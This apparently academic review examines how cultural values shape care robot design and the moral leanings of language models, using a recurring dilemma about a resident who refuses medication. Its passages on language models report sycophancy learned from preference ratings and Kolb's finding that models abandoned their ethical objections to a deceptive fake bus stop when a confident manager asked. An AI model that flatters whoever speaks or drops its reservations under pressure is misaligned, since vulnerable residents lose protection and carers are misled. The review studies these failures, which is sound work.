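*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI, only nine of which included participants from Asia. It describes one direct comparison between countries (Di, 2023). US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw it as a way to narrow income gaps between regions.

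Most of the other evidence comes from studies of a single country or region. One study linked German practitioners' concern for ethics to the country's tradition of works councils, and another linked Norwegians' interest in involving users to a tradition of participatory design. In several studies of Asian practitioners, technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down ethics, often saying that their employers put innovation first.

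These differences may be due more to law and employers than to upbringing. European practitioners often said they knew about privacy because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and many in the US and UK first took an interest when their company introduced a policy. If that is the main explanation, an engineer who moves from Seoul to Munich will soon choose the same defaults as her new colleagues.

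Differences in attitudes also do not necessarily produce different robots. An attitude has to change a design decision, and that decision has to remain in place despite legal advice, customer demands and deadlines. Writers on robotics argue for a link between cultural background and encoded principles more often than they measure it. Researchers could measure it by giving teams in several countries the same reminder device and the same brief, then comparing the duties, waiting times and data recipients they choose.

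Research on values in robotics is concentrated in a few places. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on robots in health care, education and the home. By their count, all the authors worked in North America or Western Europe. The participants in the 25 empirical studies came from the same regions, apart from some in Brazil and China. The reviewers searched only for papers in English, which excludes work that Japanese or Korean researchers publish in their own languages. This probably explains part of the imbalance.

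A change to the review's list of values shows how such a concentration could matter. The first list, drawn from the literature, included *access*, meaning that "the users or others" can see the data the robot collects. Abbo and colleagues revised the list after discussions with technology ethicists recruited from around Europe. They moved access from the empowerment heading to the privacy heading, and its description now refers to "the users, or people selected by them".

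Many residents would welcome that change. In the medication dilemma, it means a daughter can see the record of missed tablets only if her mother has chosen her. The list is now the basis of a web tool for robot designers, but it does not include some families' expectation of being told as a matter of course. The researchers did not invite ethicists from other regions, who might have chosen the same words.

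### Culturally robust robots

A robot's design can reflect assumptions from the place where it was built, whether or not its designers are aware of them. One roboticist in Cheon and Su's collection said that most Japanese people accept the idea of a mind, or *kokoro*, in an artificial thing, but that this idea is very difficult to introduce in America and Europe. A designer who accepts it might give a medication robot a face and a voice that sounds disappointed when someone refuses a dose. Someone who regards the robot as an appliance could find that voice manipulative.

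Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee responded to this problem in *Towards Culturally Robust Robots* (2014). In their view, culture changes, partly because of robots, so designers cannot simply look up a nation's traits and program them in. To build a robot that people in different cultural settings can understand and use, designers have to examine their own assumptions as well as the users'. For example, a team might discover that it designed its reminder software for a resident who lives alone and manages her own medication, when in many homes a daughter-in-law manages it.

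Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, criticise robotics research for mostly equating culture with nationality, which ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. They see culture as something that emerges between people, and conclude that nobody can explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. This makes the designer's task harder, because a robot still needs some behaviour when it first arrives in a home.

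### Care-centred value-sensitive design

*Value-sensitive design*, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a way to consider human values throughout a project. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation, moving back and forth between them as the design develops. In the conceptual part, they ask whose values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical part, they study the people the technology will affect. In the technical part, they work out which features support or hinder the values.

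Critics objected that this method does not establish which values matter. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, takes them from Tronto's care ethics: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity (the response of the person who receives the care). Her *care-centred value-sensitive design* has six steps:

1. Visit the place where the robot will work and describe the care there as it really happens.
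2. Work out how the four values appear in that care, and who is responsible for what.
3. Describe the robot's appearance, what it can do alone and what it needs a person for.
4. Describe the care again with the robot in it.
5. Compare the two descriptions, looking at roles, relationships and the four values.
6. Recommend changes to the robot, to the way people use it or to policy.

A team can repeat the steps with each new prototype. If the robot does not exist yet, the team has to imagine it in use.

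In *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (2015), Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe lifting a patient out of bed in two ways, as moving a body from one place to another or as an occasion for a nurse to check on the patient and build trust. These descriptions favour different machines. Van Wynsberghe had earlier compared a robot that lifts patients by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears. Both can lift competently, but the nurse in the suit is still holding the patient, so she can notice a wince and the patient can ask her to slow down. If the robot works alone, the designers have to find some other way to preserve that contact.

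For medication, the first description might be of a nurse who hands over a tablet, hears that it causes dizziness and offers to ask the doctor about a different one. A dispenser could deliver every dose correctly but leave out that conversation, which would count as a loss of attentiveness at step 5. The University of Twente's *Designing robots with care* (2012), an article about van Wynsberghe's work, includes the objection that a robot cannot talk to patients and convince them that they need their drugs. A robot with a language model can now try to persuade patients, so designers also have to decide whether it should.

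### Tools for engineers

In a 2023 review of social robots in aged care, Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott call van Wynsberghe's method influential, but *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that no known empirical study had followed it. Landuyt tried to follow the method during an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics firm, and found that it goes straight from describing the robot (step 3) to describing the care with the robot in it (step 4), with no guidance for the programming and testing in between.

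The four engineers Landuyt interviewed there said they wanted to build something patients needed. But one said that a patient's experience is harder to measure than the number of kilograms a robot can lift, so it is difficult to take into account. The project lead said the team left such checks to the last moment because it had no structure for them. Landuyt concludes that engineers want to build ethical robots but lack the tools to turn a value into a technical specification.

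This claim is plausible, but it rests on interviews with four people at one small firm, conducted by the firm's own intern. Few engineers would tell an interviewer that they don't care about patients. One of the four also said he hadn't thought much about values while programming. Better tools might have reminded him to, but he might also have ignored them.

The project's interviews with care staff and engineers also showed that they used the same words differently:

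| Value | Care staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body and unspoken signals | A sensor detecting something |
| Competence | The patient trusts the robot | The robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | A light or a click confirms an input |
| Justice | Older people are not left out | One standard solution works for everyone |

A medication robot that clicks when a resident acknowledges a reminder is responsive in the engineers' sense, but may not be in the care staff's sense if she has just said that the tablets make her ill.

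Landuyt translated each value into a norm and then into a technical requirement. Responsiveness, for example, became movement that people can easily interpret, and then a navigation program that signals which side the robot will pass on. Twenty people, including care receivers, care staff and managers, compared this program with a standard one. Those from the hospital mostly preferred the standard program, although the robot moved less smoothly with it, while those from the care home preferred the new one, which made the robot give way early.

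### Who still chooses the values

One objection to all these methods is that designers still choose the values. Van Wynsberghe accepts that another ethical theory could replace care ethics, so the team has to choose a theory before it starts. She also holds that care responds to needs, such as water, and not to mere wants, such as beer. She leaves it to roboticists and robot ethicists to debate what people need in order to be well.

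In the medication dilemma, it matters a great deal who decides what the patient needs. Suppose a woman of 88 refuses a tablet because she would rather have a clear head than a lower risk of stroke. If the designers decide that she needs the tablet, they will treat her refusal as an obstacle to good care. If her own idea of a good life determines what she needs, good care may mean respecting her refusal. A robot could be attentive and competent in either case, so those qualities cannot settle who should decide.

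Landuyt's project had to make similar choices. Its interviews yielded six values, but the design used only attentiveness, responsiveness and justice. The stated reason was that these were the most common and caused the most friction between engineers and care staff. The design left out responsibility, which to the care staff meant relieving them of work, though a designer who had worked alone on a ward might have kept it.

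Cheon and Su recommend that designers hold workshops with people roboticists rarely consult, such as children and lawyers. But the designers usually decide whom to invite and what to do with the answers. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) adds that care-centred design neglects the political structures that determine who does care work. This neglect could distort the comparison at step 5. If one care worker looks after thirty residents at night, almost any robot that reports missed tablets will seem an improvement, and the team may never ask why there is only one care worker.

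The objection is sound, but no design method could avoid it completely, because someone has to decide what the robot does on its first day. A method can affect whether other people can find and challenge that decision. If the designers record that the robot informs daughters because the families they visited expected it, a resident can reply that her family is different. She could hardly do that if the rule were an unexplained constant in the source code. To get the robot changed, though, she also needs a setting she can alter or someone who is obliged to listen to her. Care-centred design guarantees neither, since its last step produces recommendations that the firm can ignore.

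## Moral values that a care robot takes from a language model

A resident who wants to challenge her robot's values has little information about them if the robot runs on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict likely next words. When she refuses a pill, the robot may ask why, urge her to reconsider or offer to ring her daughter, even if nobody wrote a rule for any of these replies. The values behind the reply come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the model maker's guidelines, the robot firm's instructions and perhaps the language she speaks.

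### Robots that use language models

Hyodol, the South Korean doll that chats through ChatGPT, is one such robot. Another is ElliQ, a talking companion that looks like a desk lamp, which the Israeli firm Intuition Robotics makes for older people who live alone. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report that ElliQ now combines several language models under the firm's own controlling software. ElliQ also keeps track of its users' medicines. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a 63-year-old user in Maryland who now remembers to take all ten of hers.

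Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, 2025) compared a robot in a Paris hospital's geriatric unit before and after they added a language model. Qiu, Liu and Hao (*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, 2026) report that the robot's average acceptability rating rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30.

In most of the care robots that Qiu and colleagues reviewed, the model handles the conversation while conventional software still controls the movements. A common safeguard is an instruction in the model's prompt, such as a ban on medical advice. In such a robot, the model might word medication reminders while a fixed rule determines when to report a missed dose. The model's values would still matter, because a resident who wants to skip a tablet may give in to a robot that keeps producing new arguments.

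### From training text to the firm's instructions

A language model first learns from text, most of it in English and from the internet. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), it absorbs cultural assumptions from this text. For example, if most of the text treats an adult's prescriptions as her own business, the model's replies will probably do the same. But a reply is hard to trace to particular sentences. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 26,000 responses to moral dilemmas with training text and found only about 3% word-for-word overlap. Unlike a clause in GenEth, a language model's reply usually has no single case behind it that a critic could dispute.

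The maker then adjusts the model with *preference ratings*. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the maker trains the model further to give answers that this program scores highly. A rater who thinks it rude to question an old man's refusal passes on that moral view by picking the politer answer.

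Ratings can also teach a model *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whoever is talking to it, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, gives this preference as part of the explanation. Sycophancy could cause particular trouble in a care robot, since the resident, her daughter and the nurse may all talk to it and want different things.

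Some makers also train models on written guidelines. In *Constitutional AI*, the maker writes a list of principles, sometimes with input from the public, and the model uses the list to criticise and revise its own answers. The results serve as training data in place of human ratings. Anyone can read and criticise a published list, but a principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" does not settle whether a third reminder is disrespectful, so the model's answer still depends on its other training.

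Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind put lists of rules into the prompts of models that control robots. With the best list, the models agreed with a benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time on which actions were undesirable. The researchers note that a very short, general list relies more on the underlying model being well-intended. They decline to recommend one list for everyone, because rules have to suit different legal and cultural settings.

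A robot firm adds its own instructions. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics that Intuition Robotics has published for its products. Two of the paper's authors work for the firm. Under the code, the robot never pretends to be human, acts in the user's best interest and shares data only with the user's explicit permission. During development, the team discussed whether a caregiver who pays for ElliQ should have a claim on the user's data, and decided to leave control with the user. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ promotes it only after the user agrees. If the user connects ElliQ to health professionals, those professionals set the medication instructions.

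These rules make clear who counts as the user and who receives the data. They also put the user's consent ahead of relatives' expectations, since a daughter who expects to hear about missed tablets needs her mother's permission first. Berlinger and colleagues studied the firm's documents and not the robot's conversations, so their work doesn't show whether ElliQ always follows the code.

In *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,000 questions from online communities for dementia caregivers and told the models to inform, coach, relate or listen. People rated the more directive, informative roles as more helpful and trustworthy, but these roles also carried greater risks. A firm that chose a robot's role by customer ratings could therefore end up with a riskier robot.

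### Measuring a model's cultural leaning

Researchers usually measure a model's cultural leaning by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of national samples. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA for this purpose from World Values Survey and Pew questions. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a cultural map of 107 countries and found that the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

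Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. They asked ten questions on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and respect for authority. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from *survival* values, which put security first, to *self-expression* values, which emphasise tolerance and individual choice. Two models refused to answer some questions, so they have no position on the map. The other ten, including four from China, are in the self-expression half.

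Nguyen and Ahmad therefore doubt that the mix of training text fully explains the leaning. But they asked every question in English, and the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

Farid and colleagues tested 13 models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' verdicts with the majority judgements of people who had answered in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Changing the language changed the verdicts but did not reliably bring them closer to local views. The best-performing model explained its verdicts mainly in terms of consequences in every language except Hindi, where it cited duty most often.

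The low score in Hindi may partly reflect the model's poorer command of the language. Whatever the cause, a Hindi-speaking resident's robot would misjudge what the people around her think is right.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

A robot firm could try to correct a language model's Western default by naming a country in the model's instructions. In the study by Tao and colleagues, this brought later GPT models closer to national opinion for 71–81% of countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* notes, however, that it did not eliminate the default.

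*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 combinations of country and language, including Egypt and Jordan in Arabic, Kenya in English and India in Hindi. It measured the gap between a model's answer and the national sample's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's approximate gap when it answered in English with no country named, and how much each prompt reduced that gap. A negative number means the gap grew.

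| Model | Starting gap | Local language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

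Using the local language without naming a country slightly worsened the match for three of the four models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the same survey and concluded that language can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. In the newer study, language also changed the answers, but on average the match improved little or not at all.

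Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country had about the same effect. It closed roughly a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, though Gemini produced a usable answer only 79% of the time. Some gap was unavoidable because the model produced one answer to each question, while the people of a country gave many. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult. None of the study's seven question categories was about health care.

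A firm that only tells its robot where the user comes from is using the weakest of the three country prompts. To get the larger effect, it would have to make the robot predict what a typical Jordanian, for example, would want and then act on that prediction. The prediction might be more accurate for Jordanians in general but still wrong for a particular user.

### How far to trust the measurements

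The main doubt about these studies is that changing only the form of a question can change a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

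When told to answer as people from 15 countries, the models gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimised prompts reduced this to 1.94 times. Even with those prompts, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's answers than to the models'.

Forced choices can also mislead. An earlier study asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose that option every time.

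For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much the answers varied with rewording and with random chance, then compared the total with the differences between models. This total was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its initial one in 25 of 29 rewordings, although its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

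Researchers who defend such tests can point out that Nguyen and Ahmad found the same Western leaning as earlier studies, despite the noise. Their noise measure shows how well a test can tell one model from another, so it counts more against ranking models than against the claim that they share a leaning. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make cultural tests fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that models lean towards self-expression values, but it does not support choosing a model for a care home in Osaka because it is slightly closer to Japan on a cultural map.

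### Tests on robots and care dilemmas

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) told four language models that they were controlling a social robot and asked them to decide whom to help first. This came closer than survey answers can to showing what a robot would do about a problem such as a missed tablet. In the care scenarios, the choices were between three residents and one in dementia therapy, a distressed child and a distressed grandparent, and a chief executive and a homeless patient in rehabilitation. Other scenarios took place in schools and public services. The researchers collected 57,600 decisions, using English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico.

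The next test was whether the models ranked the four countries in the same order as the Moral Machine study, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The overall score was 0.086, on a scale where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. About 31% of the English and Spanish results matched both the order and the general direction of human preferences, compared with about 18% of the Chinese and Japanese results.

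Naming the country did not reliably help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the match worse. Only examples of local tendencies improved it consistently. But the researchers had written these examples to fit the same country scores they used to mark the answers, so the improvement is better evidence that models can use such hints than that they know local values.

The models' choices also varied with the setting. In the rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o never chose the chief executive in 9 of 16 conditions. But when choosing between a celebrity and an ordinary traveller who needed a ticket rebooked, it chose the celebrity every time in 14 of 16. These were text scenarios with two permitted answers, so the objection to forced choices applies. The scenarios also test who gets help first, and preferences about whom to spare in a car crash may not carry over to dementia therapy.

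*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models that roboticists use to interpret images and plan actions. The models chose among several actions in 8,707 household scenes with computer-generated pictures. By default, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and they neglected privacy. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a value that conflicted with its default choice, it picked a suitable action only 13–25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Models often failed even when they could identify which value an action served.

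This is a serious problem for any firm that expects one line in a prompt to make its robot put privacy first. Extra training helped much more, raising one small model's success in these conflicts from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models were small enough to run on modest hardware, and larger models may follow instructions in a prompt better.

Kolb tested language models on a real dispute in dementia care. Some care homes install a fake bus stop, where residents who want to leave can sit and wait for a bus that never comes. This may calm residents, but it also deceives them. Kolb asked four models about the practice using five prompts, which ranged from a neutral question to one in which an experienced ward manager, whose team was already in favour, asked for help. Each model answered each prompt only five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, then scored all 100 answers on seven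 ethical criteria, such as whether they mentioned the deception. GPT-5 scored 7.0 on the neutral question and 4.0 on the manager's request, while Mistral Large scored 6.0 and 0.2.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the manager asked for help with the installation rather than an assessment, and not because of sycophancy. No human experts checked the scores. Still, a care robot that abandons its ethical reservations when a manager sounds confident would protect residents poorly.

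Models show different priorities in tests with medical dilemmas. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, often putting fairness or the patient's autonomy ahead of the best medical outcome. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models chose autonomy and beneficence more often when the decision-maker was an individual or a medical team than when it was a committee. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) provides 50 clinical dilemmas, validated by two physicians, for comparing models directly with physicians. The same kind of model can therefore seem to favour safety in a household scene and autonomy in a clinical one, so neither is a good basis for predicting a robot's conduct.

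Nobody appears to have published a test of how a robot with a language model handles the medication dilemma in different countries, or in a working care home. Researchers could start by presenting the robot with one case, a missed blood-pressure tablet, in Korean, Hindi and English. They could reword the instructions, vary whether the resident or her daughter is speaking, and count how often the robot reminds the resident, records the missed dose or reports it. They would have to repeat the test whenever the firm switched models, because the robot's behaviour could change even if its written instructions stayed the same.

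## How moral values differ between societies and between individuals

Whether a robot's answers in Korean or Hindi suit the people around it depends on what those people think. Psychologists have studied this with questionnaires about values in general, and researchers have used one very large online experiment to ask people around the world about self-driving cars. Apart from surveys about care robots themselves, the evidence closest to the medication dilemma comes from medicine, where researchers have asked who should hear bad news and who should decide on treatment.

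### Schwartz's ten values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He reasoned that people everywhere have biological needs, have to coordinate with each other and depend on groups that must survive. He derived ten types of value from these requirements.

The table lists the values in their average order of importance in 13 countries, as reported by Schwartz and Bardi (2001) in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*. The definitions are shortened from *Values and economic performance across European welfare state regimes*.

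| Place | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | The welfare of people one often deals with |
| 2–3 (tied) | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| 2–3 (tied) | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| 4 | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself |
| 5 | Conformity | Restraint of actions likely to upset others or break social norms |
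| 6 | Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| 7 | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| 8 | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| 9 | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| 10 | Power | Prestige, and control over people and resources |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation (*openness to change*) sit opposite security, conformity and tradition (*conservation*). Universalism and benevolence sit opposite power and achievement. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience these conflicts. The medication dilemma fits the scheme quite well, since a resident who decides for herself whether to take her tablets exercises self-direction, and a robot that reports the missed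 dose to keep her safe serves security.

To measure priorities, researchers asked people to rate 56 or 57 specific values, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Besides the samples from 13 countries, Schwartz and Bardi had ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

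The average order was nearly the same in all three sets. Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each country with the average of the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies everywhere teach benevolence because families and other close groups could not function without it.

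The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa. In every black African sample, people on average rated conformity above all other values and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Data from some of these samples, including those from Nigeria and Uganda, were less reliable, which may explain part of the difference. But the pattern also appeared in the African samples without that problem, so Schwartz and Bardi treat it as a real difference in how people rank values.

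The samples were not fully representative of their countries. China's consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and the South African sample, which came closest to the average of the 13, consisted of employed white people in Midrand. Average ratings can also be highly correlated and still differ. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

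Even a ranking that everyone shared would not settle the medication dilemma. Benevolence comes first, but it could motivate both a daughter who wants her mother to take the tablets and a nurse who wants to spare the mother another argument. Self-direction is close behind and security comes right after universalism, so the values that conflict over a missed tablet are all in the top half of the list.

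### Variation between and within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combined three large data sets to measure how much people within a country share values and how much countries differ. The data covered almost 170,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, which they say refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed suitable for measuring culture as a set of shared meanings.

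That exception could matter for a care robot, because a resident who cares a lot about not upsetting anyone may acknowledge a reminder out of politeness and still not take the tablet.

A person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variance in how important they consider a value, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). The other 88–98% lies within countries, although some of it is measurement error.

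Knowing a person's country helps little in guessing their values. Suppose someone guesses how highly a stranger rates self-direction, using the average for the stranger's country instead of the average of all countries. The typical error shrinks by about 6% if country explains 12% of the variance, and by 1% if it explains 2%.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured how much answers to the World Values Survey overlapped between countries, using data from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared every pair of countries on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes. On average, two countries' answers overlapped by 84%. Men's and women's answers overlapped by 97%, and those of groups with different incomes, education or ages by 96%. Answers therefore differed more between countries than between these other groups, although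 similarity was high throughout.

Overlap figures can make differences sound smaller than they are, because two groups with what psychologists call a large difference still overlap by 69%. If two countries overlap by 84% and answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will outscore one from the other country about 61% of the time, which is not much more than the 50% expected if the countries did not differ.

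Countries are far apart on some of the topics included in the average. On a ten-point scale of whether behaviour such as abortion and homosexuality is justifiable, Pakistanis averaged 1.63 and the Dutch 6.69. The two least similar countries on this scale overlapped by only 6%. None of the 22 measures was about medical treatment, but refusing a tablet, like abortion and homosexuality, involves the question of who controls a person's body, so countries may differ more on it than the average suggests.

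Differences in moral values between countries have grown. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, followed 40 questions from the World Values Survey in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' averages moved further apart on 27 of them. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Over the same period, countries in the same region became more alike.

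Most of the divergence had happened by the fifth of the survey's seven rounds, so it may not continue. But a firm that based its robot's settings on an old survey could get even the national average wrong.

### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) examined what people want a machine to do when values conflict, which general questionnaires about values don't cover. Its website, launched in June 2016, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, usually in sessions of 13 dilemmas.

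The dilemmas varied nine factors at once: species (people or pets), number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the potential victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car had to swerve. The researchers compared choices across millions of combinations to estimate how much each factor mattered when the others varied. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages.

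Respondents worldwide most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Respondents only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and keeping the car on course.

For the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, the researchers grouped those with similar patterns of preferences. They found three clusters:

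- a *Western* cluster, with North America and many European countries;
- an *Eastern* cluster, with Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a *Southern* cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. All three clusters had about equally weak preferences for sparing pedestrians and about equally moderate preferences for sparing people who obey the law.

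National conditions predicted some of the differences. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. These links suggest that the answers reflect more than random clicking. The clusters are a rougher guide, because this kind of analysis sorts countries into groups even if they differ only by degrees. A robot with an "Eastern" setting, for example, would behave the same way in Osaka and Riyadh.

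Of the participants, 492,921 also reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion in a survey. These characteristics made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. Two women of the same age, income and religion may still choose quite differently, and a comparison of group averages would not reveal it.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants selected themselves and may not represent their countries. The participants probably resembled the internet-connected, technically minded people likely to buy driverless cars first, a very different group from care home residents. The scenarios also assumed that the car could identify everyone and predict who would die without error.

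Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the format produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. As Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* explains, participants could not choose to treat both groups the same. When researchers add that option, many people take it. Some may do so because of its wording, since few people like to oppose equality openly. In a later paper, Paulo and colleagues, who include Bigman, point out that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and propose impartiality instead. The same difficulty arises in a care home, where equal treatment could mean giving every resident three reminders or giving each as many as she wants.

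The objection is strongest for sex, fitness and status, where the effects were weaker and refusing to discriminate is a natural answer. It is less convincing for the preference for saving more lives, which doesn't depend on anyone's personal features.

A more basic limitation for care robots is that the experiment weighs some people's lives against others', so no character ever refuses help the way the resident in the medication dilemma does. The characters were also strangers to the participants, while family relationships often matter a great deal in care. Engineers have nevertheless built voting systems on the experiment's data, and Ng and Kasneci used the country rankings to judge language models that control robots.

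### Who hears the diagnosis and who decides

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, asked about conflicts much closer to those in a care home. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers shared the participants' ethnic background, and all the Korean Americans and Mexican Americans chose to be interviewed in Korean or Spanish.

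The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread to several parts of the body. Participants said whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and whether the doctor should say the patient would probably die. They also said whether the doctor, the family or the patient should be the main decision-maker about using machines to prolong life.

| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient death is likely | Patient should decide on life support |
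|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. Ethnic group predicted all three answers better than age, religion, income or education.

In each group, at least 90% thought that the doctor should tell the family about the diagnosis and the prognosis. The groups disagreed about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. The agreement about telling the family counts somewhat against designing a robot to share nothing with a daughter until her mother gives permission, even in the United States. But the participants were not asked what the doctor should do if the patient objected, and a missed tablet is much less serious than terminal cancer.

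Opinions also varied widely within the groups. Among Korean Americans aged 81 or over, 25% thought the patient should hear the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger ones. Among European Americans, 81% of Protestants wanted the patient to know that death was likely, compared with 61% of the others. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely than the rest to favour telling the patient about the cancer (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support.

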